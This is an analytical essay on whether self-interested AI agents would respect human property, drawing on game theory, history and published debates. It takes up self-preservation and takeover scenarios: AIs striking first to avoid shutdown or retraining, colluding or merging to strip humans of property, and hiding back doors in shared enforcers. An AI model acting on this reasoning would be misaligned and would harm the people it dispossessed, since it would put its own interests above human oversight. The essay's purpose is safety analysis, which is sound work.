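No human society has consisted entirely of selfish people, so we can't observe whether institutions would fail in one. But we can ask how many honest people an institution needs. Suppose that stealing from a town's treasury requires five officials to keep quiet, and that any honest official would report the theft. If 99 percent of officials are honest, the chance that all five are corrupt is one in ten billion. If half are honest, it is about 3 percent, and if only a tenth are, it is 59 percent. The town could cut that last figure to 12 percent by making theft require the silence of twenty officials instead of five. Institutions may therefore work with far fewer honest people than Byrnes thinks we have, as long as someone acts on their reports.

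If no official is honest, the town has to make reporting profitable. Suppose the five officials plan to take 20 tokens each. A reward of 30 tokens for the first to report the others would give each of them a reason to do it. But somebody has to pay that reward, and a selfish paymaster might prefer to join the plot. The law merchant model has a similar problem, since nothing in it stops a selfish judge from selling clean records.

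Selfish plotters also have trouble trusting one another, because each has to rely on the rest to share the money and keep quiet, and none of them cares about keeping a promise. So the lack of norms that makes a court harder to run also hinders plots against it.

Byrnes seems to go too far when he says that no rules come close to working when the enforcers are selfish. The farmers who monitored irrigation in Spain had a selfish reason to catch cheats, since they kept part of each fine. His claim is more convincing for armies and treasuries, where there is far more to steal and the people who are supposed to punish theft may be the thieves. If he is right about human nature, most of the Spanish farmers also cared about norms, so their success doesn't show that the rules would have worked without people who cared about norms.

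### Would AI agents care about norms?

The answer depends on how people build them. Byrnes accepts that language models, which learn largely by imitating human writing, already behave somewhat as if they had Approval Reward. Pessimists reply that this behaviour is fake or fragile and will break down as the models become more powerful. Byrnes takes no side, because he does not expect language models to lead to AI with the full range of human abilities.

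Byrnes is much more confident that agents trained mainly by reinforcement (trial and error guided by a reward) would have nothing like Approval Reward unless programmers deliberately added it. In nearly all published research, the reward depends on what the agent does, as with the engineer's button. Nobody yet knows how to add Approval Reward, and Byrnes has doubts about whether it would work in an AI. He thinks there is no way to include it at all in an idealised agent that simply maximises a fixed goal.

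Today's leading AI agents start out as language models, which developers then train further by reinforcement. The agents may pick up some regard for norms from human writing, then lose part of it during reinforcement training or learn to show it only when somebody is checking. Researchers can observe how groups of these agents behave in experiments, but it is harder to find out why.

Even if AI agents cared about norms, this might protect institutions less than it does among people. The calculation for the town treasury assumed that each official's honesty is independent of the others'. If all five officials are copies of the same AI model, they will probably all be honest or all be corrupt. A 1 percent chance that the model is corrupt would then mean roughly a 1 percent chance that all five are, rather than one in ten billion, and adding more copies would not reduce that risk.

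## Why AI agents might keep human property rights

AI agents that don't care about norms might still leave human property alone if taking it would damage rules they depend on. The economist Robin Hanson was an early advocate of relying on law for this protection. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he compared living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they look for low prices and locals who won't rob them, and they care much less about how the locals answer surveys about values. Hanson thought humans could prosper for a long time if robots kept the peace with humans under the same law they used among themselves.

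He didn't explain why robots would keep applying that law to people too weak to enforce it. Guive Assadi offers a reason in *The case for AI property rights*, which concerns expropriation, meaning taking property from its recognised owners without their consent or compensation. His argument has five steps:

1. Many different AI agents own property, and they work, invest and trade.
2. No agent controls the rest, so each has to predict what the others will do from what they have done before.
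3. If AI agents expropriate humans, every agent learns that a stronger group may dispossess a recognised owner.
4. Each agent then fears being next. It works and invests less because it may not keep the proceeds, and it finds less to buy because others have cut back too.
5. Agents that foresee this leave human property alone, even when taking it would be easy.

For this argument to work, the agents have to own things, but they don't have to like humans or want anything from them, and humans could live entirely on rents and dividends. Assadi therefore proposes that AIs with stable goals should have the right to earn wages, hold property and make contracts. Without those rights, an agent that only wanted to plant pines in the Sahara would have no savings to lose, but with them it could save up for seedlings and would risk its savings by joining a revolt.

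Companies may see little point in building agents that keep their own wages. Assadi expects companies to train agents that willingly hand over enough to cover their costs, which would give companies a commercial reason to get their agents' goals right. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), the podcast host Daniel Filan replied that a company able to do this could presumably make its agents do whatever else it wanted, so humans would hardly need the protection of property law. Assadi answered that the first agents may be easy to align with human wishes, but later generations could drift from them.

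### Property as a focal point

Two friends who agree to meet in a city without saying where may both go to the main railway station, because it stands out and each expects the other to choose it. Game theorists call such an option a focal point. Assadi thinks that secure property is also a focal point, and that it doesn't depend on affection, shared values or the balance of power.

A thief gains by taking, so property can't be only a focal point. But when a robber attacks an owner, everyone else faces a coordination problem, because each wants to be on the winning side. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a response to Hanson, describes law as a commitment by a very large group to side with whoever is being dominated. As long as most agents expect the others to defend owners, joining a robbery is dangerous, and the robbers have to recruit a majority without anyone reporting them.

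After a successful robbery, more agents would expect the next plan to rob a minority to work, so more would join. The robbers would also belong to a smaller group than before, and many of them could be in the next minority. This supports Assadi's third step, since agents could reasonably treat the robbery of humans as evidence about their own safety.

### Alaska

Assadi illustrates the argument with Alaska. Property there that the federal government doesn't own is worth roughly $1 trillion, or about $3,000 for each person in the rest of the United States. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a civil war. Assadi accepts that they don't do this partly because they care about Alaskans, but he thinks the main reason is that expropriating a whole state would destroy trust in property everywhere and lead to economic catastrophe.

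Filan pointed out that Alaskans would fight back, and that people in other states are in much the same position as Alaskans. Humans might have neither advantage among far more capable AI agents. Assadi replied that weak groups can do a lot of damage even when they lose, as insurgents do, though he didn't want to rely on this. Alaska shows that a majority can leave a weak minority's property alone. But Alaskans are also productive fellow citizens with friends and relatives in other states, so we can't tell from this example how much of the restraint comes from fear of being next.

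### Russia under War Communism

Assadi cites Russia as evidence of what happens when property becomes insecure. Between 1918 and 1921, under a policy called War Communism, the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned food from peasants and suppressed private trade. According to Assadi, industrial output fell by 80 percent, urban wages by about two-thirds and the grain harvest by 40 percent. The population of Moscow and what is now St Petersburg fell by almost 60 percent.

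Expropriation can't account for all of this. Assadi acknowledges that Russia had just fought the First World War and was in the middle of a civil war. Fighting on that scale would have cut output under any system of property. He gives no starting year for his figures, so they may include losses from before the revolution. The recovery after Lenin abandoned the policy in 1921 doesn't show how much of the damage expropriation caused, because the civil war was ending at about the same time.

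Requisitioning still plausibly reduced the harvest, because a peasant who expects soldiers to take whatever grain his family doesn't eat has little reason to sow more. But the Bolsheviks were taking from the people who grew the food and ran the factories. Their experience suggests that producers who feel unsafe produce less, which is Assadi's fourth step. It is much weaker evidence about whether producers would feel unsafe after seeing somebody else rob owners who produced nothing.

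### When taking would pay

Suppose that each AI agent earns 100 tokens a year while property is secure. If the agents together seized everything humans own, each would gain 200 tokens once. From the next year on, each would earn 10 tokens a year less, because everyone would be working and investing less. Let G be the one-off gain, L the yearly loss and δ the discount factor. The agents do at least as well by leaving humans alone when

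L × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ G, which simplifies to δ ≥ G/(G + L)

With a gain of 200 and a loss of 10, the threshold is about 0.952. Less patient agents would take the property. The threshold depends heavily on how much income falls:

| Lasting fall in each agent's yearly income | Discount factor below which taking pays |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.800 |
| 10 | 0.952 |
| 2 | 0.990 |
| 0.2 | 0.999 |

The calculation so far leaves out the risk that an agent's own property will be seized next. Suppose that after the seizure, each agent also has a 2 percent chance every year of losing its own property and all its later income. Adding this risk to the yearly loss of 10 lowers the threshold from 0.952 to about 0.892. Even a small risk of expropriation matters a good deal to an agent that expects to earn for a long time.

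Assadi expects AI agents to earn more than humans and so eventually own most property. Agents would then gain less by robbing humans, but this would protect humans only if the robbery still alarmed other owners as much as before. If the gain from robbery and the loss from alarming other owners both fell to a tenth of their size, the threshold would stay the same.

The calculation also assumes that the agents use up what they take. If they seized land that permanently brought each of them 12 tokens a year, and lost only 10 a year through lower output, they would gain from taking it no matter how patient they were.

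A more serious difficulty is that one agent may be able to steal alone. Suppose there are a thousand agents, and one of them robs a human of 200 tokens. The theft makes owners slightly more nervous, which lowers every agent's income by 0.1 tokens a year. With a discount factor of 0.95, the thief gains 200 tokens and loses future income worth 1.9, while the other agents together lose almost 1,900. Confidence in property is a public good, so a selfish agent won't forgo a profitable theft to protect it.

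Assadi suggests that AIs might stop one another from stealing from humans, because such theft would undermine the whole system of property rights. But each agent would rather leave the policing to others, which is the second-order free-rider problem again. Existing courts and police could solve that problem while they last. People already steal every day without destroying property rights, because everyone can see that theft is still a crime. The danger is theft that goes unpunished. Filan worried that each AI might have, for example, a 0.5 percent chance of starting to seize human property, and that once one started, the others would have less reason to hold back. If 200 such agents acted independently, there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one would start.

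### Owners who produce nothing

Filan's main objection is that property rights are useful because they let productive agents do their work. If humans one day do no useful work, AI agents could expropriate only owners who produce nothing. Working agents would then have no reason to worry about their own property, and output would barely fall. In the example above, L would be close to zero, so expropriation would be worthwhile for all but the most patient agents.

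*Might law save us from uncaring AI* identifies a similar weakness. People may see the robbery as a special case if an obvious boundary, clearer than any other, separates the victims from everyone else. The post therefore recommends having a wide range of robots and human-robot mixtures, all under the same laws, to blur the boundaries between groups.

Assadi replied that productive agents will not stay productive. He imagined three kinds of AI, with A the weakest and C the most capable. The A agents do some of the work now, but better AIs will eventually replace them. They will then be idle owners living on their savings, just like the humans. If they have helped establish a norm that owners who don't work can lose everything, they will have endangered themselves.

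Matthew Barnett had drawn a similar parallel in an exchange with Steven Byrnes in the comments on *Consider granting AIs freedom*. He argued that people have norms against harming the elderly partly because they know they will be old themselves. AIs might likewise protect less capable agents because they will one day be less capable than more advanced AIs. He added that AIs would gain little by harming humans who had lost their influence, because such humans would seldom get in their way, just as hunter-gatherers seldom get in anyone's way today.

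The comparison with old age has limits, and Assadi didn't want to rely on it too heavily. People protect the old partly because they love their parents. Old people also die, whereas obsolete AI agents might keep their property indefinitely. Unless the economy grew fast enough, idle owners would then hold a growing share of it, and each generation would be more tempted to rob them.

It is also unclear why future AIs would spare the A agents merely because the A agents had once spared humans. They would have a selfish reason to do so if every generation followed the rule "spare idle owners as long as all earlier generations did". Suppose a generation gives up 20 tokens by sparing the idle owners it finds, and will have savings of 100 tokens when it becomes idle itself. It should follow the rule if it values a token in the next generation's time at 0.2 or more of a token now. But robbing idle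 owners is also an equilibrium, because a generation that expects to be robbed regardless does best by robbing the last one. Assadi's reply shows that selfish agents could protect idle owners, but only if they expect one another to do so. Existing law supports that expectation because it already protects people who live off their investments.

The reply also assumes that AI progress has no foreseeable end. If everyone knew which generation would be the last to become obsolete, the generation that replaced it would rob it, since the replacements would never become obsolete themselves and so would have nothing to fear. The generation expecting to be robbed would then have no reason to spare those before it, and so on back to the humans. Filan thought AI might eventually reach its physical limits, but both men considered this remote. Assadi added that agents might become obsolete even then,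 because fashions change. For example, the AIs that are best at making one kind of children's bracelet might be no good at making the next.

Upgrades could weaken the argument much sooner. An agent that can keep improving itself need never become idle. Assadi asked why humans couldn't be upgraded too, perhaps as digital copies of their brains. Filan thought AIs would be easier to upgrade, because engineers can design them for it from the start, while human brains didn't evolve to be upgraded. If only AIs can keep up, the category "owners who can't be upgraded" would separate humans from AIs fairly cleanly.

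The reply also depends on there being many different kinds of AI. Filan described a future in which the best AIs do 60 percent of the work, weaker AIs do the other 40 percent, and humans do none. The best AIs will never be obsolete, so they have no reason to fear being next. Assadi answered that they would still need the weaker AIs, which might strike or demand higher wages after seeing what happened to the humans. Filan suggested that the best AIs could kill the weaker ones and run more copies of themselves on the captured computers. Assadi replied that the weaker AIs could wreck their data centres first, and that small, cheap models might always suit simple work better, so the best AIs would have to build them again. How well this protects humans depends on how much the weaker AIs contribute and how easily they could be replaced.

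Assadi still put the risk of a catastrophe such as human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5 to 10 percent if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. His main remaining worry is a single AI, or a tightly coordinated group, that quickly outgrows the rest of the economy and no longer needs anyone else's confidence.

### Trade between humans and AI agents

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, also want AIs to have property and contract rights, but their argument relies on gains from trade rather than fear of being next. They start with a game between humans and AIs that have conflicting goals and roughly human-level power. Each side can attack the other or ignore it. An attack by humans includes shutting the AIs down or retraining them, while an attack by AIs means permanently disempowering humans.

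| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AIs |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs ignore the humans | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to attack. Each then gets 1,000, when both could have had 3,000. Salib and Goldstein think present law encourages this outcome because an AI is its owner's property. A company will want to replace an AI whose goals differ from its own, and an AI that expects this has reason to act first. The threat of legal penalties would do little to deter it, since it already expects to be shut down.

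Giving AIs only a right not to be deleted might not help. Humans could still put the AIs to work, but they would have to leave the AIs more than 1,000 to make obeying better than attacking. Humans would also have to keep more than 3,000, or they would do better by leaving the AIs alone. Humans could meet both conditions if the winner of a one-sided attack gets 5,000, but not if the winner gets only 3,999. The AIs might also doubt that humans would keep a promise that leaves humans worse off.

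With enforceable contracts, the two sides can trade. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time. Salib and Goldstein assume that each exchange is worth 3 to each side. That is far less than the 5,000 a side could gain by attacking, but an attack ends trade, and after 1,667 exchanges each side has earned more than 5,000. Property rights are necessary too, because an AI has no reason to trade if its owner can take whatever it earns.

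Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and write that including it would generally just mean more exchanges were needed. That is true only if the traders are very patient. An endless series of exchanges is worth 3/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor from one exchange to the next, and this reaches 5,000 only if δ is at least 0.9994. If δ is lower, no number of exchanges is enough. Frequent trade makes this condition easier to meet. At a thousand exchanges a day, each side would need to value a payoff tomorrow at only about 55% of the same payoff today.

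Even with contracts, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. Contracts turn the social dilemma into a coordination problem, in which each side must trust that the other will choose peace. If lasting trade is worth 6,000 to each side, trading is better when the other side is at least 50 percent likely to trade. If it is worth 10,000, a 17 percent chance is enough. Salib and Goldstein argue that granting AIs legal rights would help by signalling that humans intend to trade.

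They also cite evidence that economic ties reduce conflict among people. In one randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. This supports the idea, but people who trade may also come to like or understand one another, and selfish AI agents might not.

Trade can protect humans only while they have something to sell. Selling land or other resources would work for a time, but once the AIs had bought what they wanted, humans would have to offer labour. Salib and Goldstein argue that this labour could stay valuable even if AIs were better at every task. They give the example of a lawyer who could do her own taxes in half an hour but earns $1,000 an hour from clients. She is better off paying an accountant $300, even though the accountant takes twice as long. Similarly, an AI short of computer chips might hire humans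 to maintain its servers so that it could use every chip for more valuable work.

This depends on which resource the AIs are short of. Humans can live without computer chips, but they need energy. If energy were the scarcest resource, the AIs would use more of it by hiring humans than by doing the work themselves. Salib and Goldstein accept that the AIs would then have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and let humans starve. Assadi's argument could still apply, since it doesn't require humans to sell anything, but only if there were several AIs that feared one another. Salib and Goldstein's game treats all AIs as a single player, which would have no other AI to fear.

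## How AI agents might drop or redraw property rights

AI agents could need secure property among themselves and still take everything humans own, because a society can rely on property rights without granting them to everyone. Slave-owning societies, for example, enforced contracts between free people while treating enslaved people as property.

Assadi expects AI agents to leave human property alone because they fear being robbed next. That fear would disappear if one AI ruled alone. It would weaken if the agents found a better way to judge whom to trust than watching how others treat owners. It might never arise if the agents kept property and courts but excluded humans from both.

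### One AI in charge

*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes several ways a single AI could gain control of the world. One AI might turn a breakthrough into a lead that no rival could overcome. Rival AIs might also build a joint successor to pursue a combination of their goals, or merge their minds to avoid wasteful competition.

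Yudkowsky and Soares count any number of copies as one AI if they all work towards the same end. Like the pine-planters who shared a goal, such copies wouldn't need property rights to stop them stealing from one another.

Yudkowsky and Soares think it is hard to say whether a single AI will dominate. Assadi thinks a sudden lead is unlikely, since it would probably require AI to speed up its own development by writing better AI software. In the model he uses, whether progress speeds up depends on how many times software efficiency doubles whenever the total research effort to date doubles. If that number is above one, each improvement brings the next one sooner; otherwise, progress fizzles out. Assadi gives roughly even odds that the number for recent AI is above one. But he expects lower returns in a sudden spurt, because there would be no time to build more chips and the AI would have to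 produce all its own data. He puts the chance of such a spurt at 5 to 10 percent.

That estimate doesn't cover AIs that merge or build a joint successor, which they could do gradually and without any of them having a lead.

### Hens and mice

Yudkowsky and Soares think humans would be in danger even if many AIs shared a working legal system. Two AIs could agree to negotiate before touching each other's things and still not recognize that most of the Earth belongs to humans, since humans couldn't put up much of a fight. Assadi would expect each AI to worry that robbing a human would make it look like a thief. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that nobody thinks a farmer is a thief for collecting eggs from a hen in his barn. People respect one another's property but did not respect the dodo's, and until fairly recently they often ignored the property of people from other cultures.

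Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose founding laws give most of the property to mice. The mice make all the big decisions by running over a board with the options written on it, and the human residents are supposed to obey. Nobody could predict when the humans would revolt, but Yudkowsky and Soares are confident that the humans would end up with nearly all the power. They expect AIs far more capable than humans to do much the same in a world that humans own.

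The hen comparison leaves out that humans are already recognised as owners under laws that AI agents would also be using. Hens have never been legal owners, so a farmer who takes their eggs doesn't break a rule that other farmers rely on. An AI that robbed a human would be more like a farmer who took eggs from a neighbour's barn, at least until the other AIs agreed to stop recognising humans as owners.

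Mice can't sign a contract or complain to a court. Assadi cites the researcher Katja Grace's argument that people don't trade with ants mainly because they can't communicate with them. Ants could do useful work, such as cleaning pipes, if we could explain the job and agree on a price. Filan objected that people kill pigs even though a pig understands well enough that it doesn't want to die. Assadi replied that animals don't keep a rule against killing either, and that most people have never considered that AIs might one day treat people the way people treat pigs. But his own argument depends on what the robbers fear, not on how the victims behave. Filan's example shows that people can deny a class of creatures a basic protection without fearing that they will lose it themselves.

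Assadi also doubts that AI agents would divide the world into AIs and humans. Most natural boundaries between groups never lead to war, and the members of a mixed group of humans and AIs might have more in common with one another than all AIs do. He thinks that denying AIs rights would make the boundary more important, and points out that slave revolts have often ended in indiscriminate massacres of free people.

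AI agents could also take human property less openly, by taxing it. Suppose an acre would rent for 50 tokens a year as a site for computers, but its human owner grows food on it. An annual land tax of 45 tokens an acre would force most such owners to sell at about a tenth of the old price, because a buyer would keep only 5 tokens of rent a year. Agents that lived on their wages would lose little, and might gain if the revenue paid for something they used. The tax would treat all landowners alike, so it would probably frighten working agents less than a robbery would, even though a later majority could use the same method against them.

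### Programs that read each other

Assadi assumes that each agent has to guess others' behavior from their past actions, but software may not have to guess. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) showed that two players who meet only once can cooperate if each submits a program that can read the other's code.

In the exchange of favours from earlier sections, helping takes 1 from the giver and gives 2 to the receiver. Two strangers who meet only once would both refuse to help, which makes this a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Now suppose a computer plays for them by running the programs they submit, and both submit this one:

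If the other program's text is the same as mine, help. Otherwise, refuse.

The texts match, so both programs help and each player gains 1. A player who submits anything else gets no help and ends with 0 at best. Since neither player can gain by being the only one to change programs, the pair is what Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium. Sustaining the same favours through repeated dealing required a discount factor of at least 0.5, but here the players don't need to care about the future.

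The method works for any number of players, but it allows many different outcomes. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any feasible outcome that leaves each player at least as well off as that player could guarantee alone. In the four-player public-goods game, anyone can guarantee 20 tokens by keeping them. Programs can therefore sustain full contributions, which leave everyone with 32. They can also let one player keep everything and end with 44 while the others contribute and end with 24 each. The players still have to bargain over which program to submit, and a player who can't submit one is excluded from the agreement.

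Matching texts exactly is also fragile, because two programs that do the same thing but name a variable differently would refuse to help each other. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, warned that a population of such programs would resemble an "all-out war between incompatible cliques". They proposed FairBot, a program that helps if it can prove that the other program will help it.

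Two FairBots help each other, even though each one's decision seems to depend on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Let S be the statement that both programs help. If a proof of S exists, each program will find it and help, so S will be true. The logical system that the programs use can itself prove that if S is provable, then S is true. Löb's theorem states that whenever such a system can prove this, it can also prove S. Both programs therefore find a proof of S and help. This works even if different people wrote the two FairBots in different programming languages.

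Programs can also simulate each other instead of searching for proofs, but if each always simulated the other, neither would finish. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program that helps without simulating with a small fixed probability, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies what it does. If that probability is 10 percent, two of these programs stop after about ten layers of simulation on average. The innermost program helps, and each layer above copies the one below, so both programs help.

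### Why a FairBot might be too kind

FairBot also helps a program that helps everybody. Barasz and colleagues consider this a waste, so they designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would not help a program that never helps. PrudentBot therefore helps FairBot and other PrudentBots but exploits any program that helps unconditionally.

They defend this with the example of someone who has a cold. The virus could have mutated and made its host much sicker, but it didn't. In principle, the host could reciprocate by going out and infecting friends. Nobody feels obliged to, because the virus would have behaved the same way whatever its host did.

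Humans could end up in the same position as the virus. Suppose most people would respect AI agents' property however the agents treated them. An agent that reasoned like PrudentBot would then have no reason to respect people's property in return. People would do better if they could prove that their good behaviour depended on how the agents behaved, but they have no source code to show. Barasz and colleagues noted that one might well negotiate with a virus that could predict its host's behaviour.

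They did not think they had shown that intelligent agents will cooperate in practice. Their programs need a perfectly reliable exchange of code and possibly an enormous amount of computation. They also did not settle how three agents that could read one another's code would divide a prize that any two of them could claim together.

But AI agents may not need complete information about one another. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that have only partial information about their opponents, such as their model family. In its prisoner's dilemma experiments, the more the programs could know about each other, the more cooperation they could sustain in equilibrium. Cooperation also became more common when successful programs spread through a population.

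### Can AI agents read one another?

FairBot is a few lines of code, whereas today's leading AI agents are neural networks with billions of numerical settings. Assadi objects that such networks are opaque even to themselves and are more like brains than verifiable software. He isn't sure that being able to share their settings would give AIs any advantage over people, whose brains can also be scanned.

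Agents could get around this by writing ordinary code that acts for them in a particular deal. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can understand such code. The models read 239 programs for playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predicted which ones would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time, even without the comments and descriptive names that might have revealed the answer.

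That would be accurate enough for the exchange of favours. Suppose agents help whenever they predict that the other side's program will help, and are right with probability q. A program that helps earns 2q − 1 on average, and a program that refuses earns 2(1 − q), so helping is better if q is above 0.75. If the favour were worth only 1.2 to the receiver instead of 2, q would have to be above about 0.92. But the programs in the test weren't written to fool the models reading them. A program also binds an agent only in the actions it controls, so code that pays for a delivery doesn't stop the agent from stealing the buyer's computers.

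Assadi also argues that perfectly rational agents can fail to reach agreements. The political scientist James Fearon made a similar argument about war in 1995. Suppose two AIs dispute chips worth 100 tokens. Each is equally likely to win a fight, and fighting costs each side 10 tokens. Each therefore expects 40 from a fight, so both would prefer an even split, which gives them 50 each. They may still fight if neither knows how strong the other is, because both have a reason to exaggerate their strength.

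They may also fight if one of them is growing stronger. Suppose that by next year it will have a 90 percent chance of winning. The weaker AI could expect to gain nothing by fighting then and would have to accept almost any demand, so it might prefer to fight now. A lasting promise of an even split would prevent this, but the growing AI would gain by breaking the promise once it was stronger.

If AIs could read each other's minds, they could check each other's strength and intentions, which would help with both problems. But an AI that reveals its strength might show an opponent where to attack. An AI with honest intentions today could also have different ones after its next round of training, so its commitments would have to bind its later versions too.

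### A jointly built enforcer

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest two ways for AIs to deal with minds that are hard to read. The AIs could redesign themselves so that others could easily verify their honesty, or they could oversee the construction of another AI that both sides trusted to represent them. Yudkowsky and Soares think humans couldn't join such a deal, because humans aren't skilled enough to tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them.

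Assadi calls such an enforcer a treaty bot. He finds it the most intriguing of the proposed devices, but doubts that it would solve every problem. One of its builders could secretly add a flaw or a back door that a less capable builder might be unable to find.

Less capable AIs would then have the same difficulty as humans. If only the best AIs could safely use treaty bots, the rest would have some reason to worry when the best AIs started robbing those who couldn't. Filan thought it would be a strange coincidence if humans had already discovered every major way of cooperating. One new way might be to run a copy of a possible business partner through a thousand situations to see whether it ever commits fraud. Assadi agreed that this would be useful, but he similarly thought that some AIs unable to use a new method would still matter to the economy.

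### Would these devices replace institutions?

A treaty bot is an institution, since the agents make its rules and it changes what they gain by breaking them. Two programs that read each other are less clearly one. Each responds to the other as a grim trigger would, without a judge. But something has to guarantee that the program a player shows is the one that will run. In Tennenholtz's version, the computer that runs both programs provides this guarantee, and Tennenholtz accepts that one may view the computer as a mediator. Duclaux and colleagues use "program" broadly enough to include company bylaws and national constitutions.

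AI agents with these devices would therefore probably still have institutions, and might still have property. But because they could inspect one another, they would no longer have to judge each partner by its record. This would also ease the shortage of information that makes repeated dealing hard in large groups. An agent that could verify that its partner would never rob another AI would have no reason to worry if that partner robbed a human. So as AI agents became better at trusting one another, they would have less need to respect human property rights as evidence of good faith.

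### Robbing together

An AI that would lose by robbing humans on its own might still gain by joining a thousand others, because an equilibrium only ensures that no agent can gain by acting alone.

Ali and Liu (2026), in *Coalitions in Repeated Games*, work out when players can deter such groups. They begin with three women who must decide each month which two of them will share a room.

| | With Ann | With Bella | With Carol | Alone |
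|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann gets | – | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Bella gets | 2 | – | 3 | 1 |
| Carol gets | 3 | 2 | – | 1 |

If Ann and Bella share, Bella and Carol would both gain by moving in together. Whichever pair shares, the woman left out can make one of them a better offer. But suppose everyone expects that if Carol lures Bella away this month, Carol will leave Bella for Ann next month. If Bella moves, she gets 3 this month and 1 in every later month, instead of 2 every month. She turns Carol down if her discount factor is at least 0.5. The expectation that Carol will leave is believable because Carol likes Ann best.

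A group can act only if all its members agree, so making one member unwilling is enough to stop it. Ali and Liu call that member the scapegoat. They proved that sufficiently patient players can deter groups this way in a wide range of games, unless the members' payoffs always rise and fall together. In that case, the members can't be turned against one another, so they behave like a single player.

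AI agents could protect human property by punishing one scapegoat after any robbery. The other agents would stop trading with whichever robber comes first on a public list. Suppose, as before, that each agent earns 100 tokens a year and would gain 200 once by joining a robbery. The first-listed robber would lose 100 a year, so it would refuse to join if its discount factor were above about 0.67. The first-listed member of any smaller group would refuse for the same reason. The threshold was 0.952 when a robbery lowered every agent's income by 10 tokens a year.

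Punishing everybody equally works badly against groups. Under a grim trigger, traders who have stopped cooperating would all gain by agreeing to cooperate again, so they have little to fear from the punishment. Ali and Liu proved that in the prisoner's dilemma no scheme that always treats the players alike can deter both individuals and groups, however patient the players are. This is a problem for Assadi, because the loss of confidence he predicts after a robbery would hurt all the AI agents more or less equally, giving them a common interest in restoring confidence. AI agents that could make reliable agreements might do so quickly, although a common interest alone wouldn't remove their fear.

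It also matters whether payments within a group are public or secret. If they are public, other agents can see how the robbers divided the proceeds and choose a scapegoat who can't come out ahead. If they are secret, the robbers can compensate whoever the others plan to punish, and Ali and Liu proved that no scheme can then push the group's total payoff below what it could secure by acting as a single player.

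Ali and Liu's results suggest that many AI agents with different goals could protect humans from a joint robbery, but not that they would choose to. The same theorem also covers arrangements that leave humans with barely more than the least that others can force on them. Ali and Liu assume, too, that members of a group can't bind themselves to later behaviour. Carol, for example, can't make a binding promise to Bella that she won't leave her for Ann. Two AIs that could read each other's programs might be able to make that promise, and then the threat to the scapegoat would fail. Copies of one model that shared a goal wouldn't need a binding promise.

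### Conquered peoples

Conquest offers a rough historical test, because conquerors were often free to take the property of a much weaker group. Assadi thinks people exaggerate how often they took everything. The British did not confiscate all property in India, and some royal houses that predated British rule kept their lands until 1948. He also told Filan that the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles, and that the Mongols dropped a plan to turn conquered Chinese farmland into pasture after an adviser suggested taxing the farmers instead.

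These conquerors had practical reasons for restraint. Local rulers made a conquered country easier to govern, and farmers could pay taxes only if they still had land to farm. The cases suggest that conquerors often spare people who are useful to them. They provide much less evidence about what would happen to owners who had nothing to offer.

The removal of the Cherokees is a harder case for Assadi because the Cherokees already had legal ties to the people who took their land. They had signed treaties with the United States, adopted modern farming and set up a government similar to the American one. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. Georgia distributed the land to white settlers by lottery anyway, and the federal government later forced most of the Cherokees to move to what is now Oklahoma.

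Assadi considers the removal irrational as well as unjust. He blames President Andrew Jackson's racism and the government's failure to keep settlers off Cherokee land. He argues that the removal later hurt Americans, because other tribes no longer trusted their offers and the wars in the West became worse. If so, it was other Native Americans who learned to fear they would be next. White landowners had little reason to think that Georgia would give away their farms by lottery too, and they went on buying land and investing. The Cherokees' experience therefore fits the exclusion argument better than Assadi's.

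Assadi prefers Thomas Jefferson's earlier policy, but that wouldn't have left the Cherokees' property secure either. Jefferson wanted tribes to take up modern farming so that they would need perhaps only a tenth of their land. They would then give up the rest in sales that Assadi calls semi-coerced. When Filan asked about partial expropriation, Assadi agreed that Jefferson's plan was economically rational, though he didn't call it just. AI agents that reasoned the same way might leave humans enough to live on and take the rest.

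Assadi's clearest case of a rational conqueror taking everything is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia about 12,000 years ago. By the time Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had lost many technologies, although historians dispute how many. The colonists killed many Tasmanians in a brief war and moved the survivors to a small island, where most died. Assadi attributes this to the enormous gap in power and the lack of a shared system of property. He also writes that negotiation was impossible because the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with.

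In 1846, however, a group of Tasmanian survivors on Flinders Island petitioned Queen Victoria, saying that the colonists had not captured them and that they had given up their country under an agreement with the governor. If they were right, the two sides could negotiate, but the Tasmanians had no court that would hold the colonists to the agreement.

Assadi concludes that humans would be in most danger if a powerful and clearly separate society of AIs appeared suddenly. He is more hopeful if many kinds of AI develop gradually and work alongside humans in the same organisations. He compares this to a man selling ice cream on a beach, who is far less sophisticated than Amazon but has no reason to fear that Amazon will take his cart. But the seller is safe because the police and courts would act against Amazon. The Cherokees lacked that protection even after winning in the US Supreme Court,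 because nobody with enough power was willing to enforce the ruling.

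## What groups of AI agents have done in experiments

Researchers have begun to test groups of AI agents by having language models play economic games, share limited resources and work on the same software. In most of these experiments, people write the rules and the agents decide whether to follow them. In a few, the agents write rules or settle disputes themselves, which is closer to what a society of AI agents would have to do to maintain property and law.

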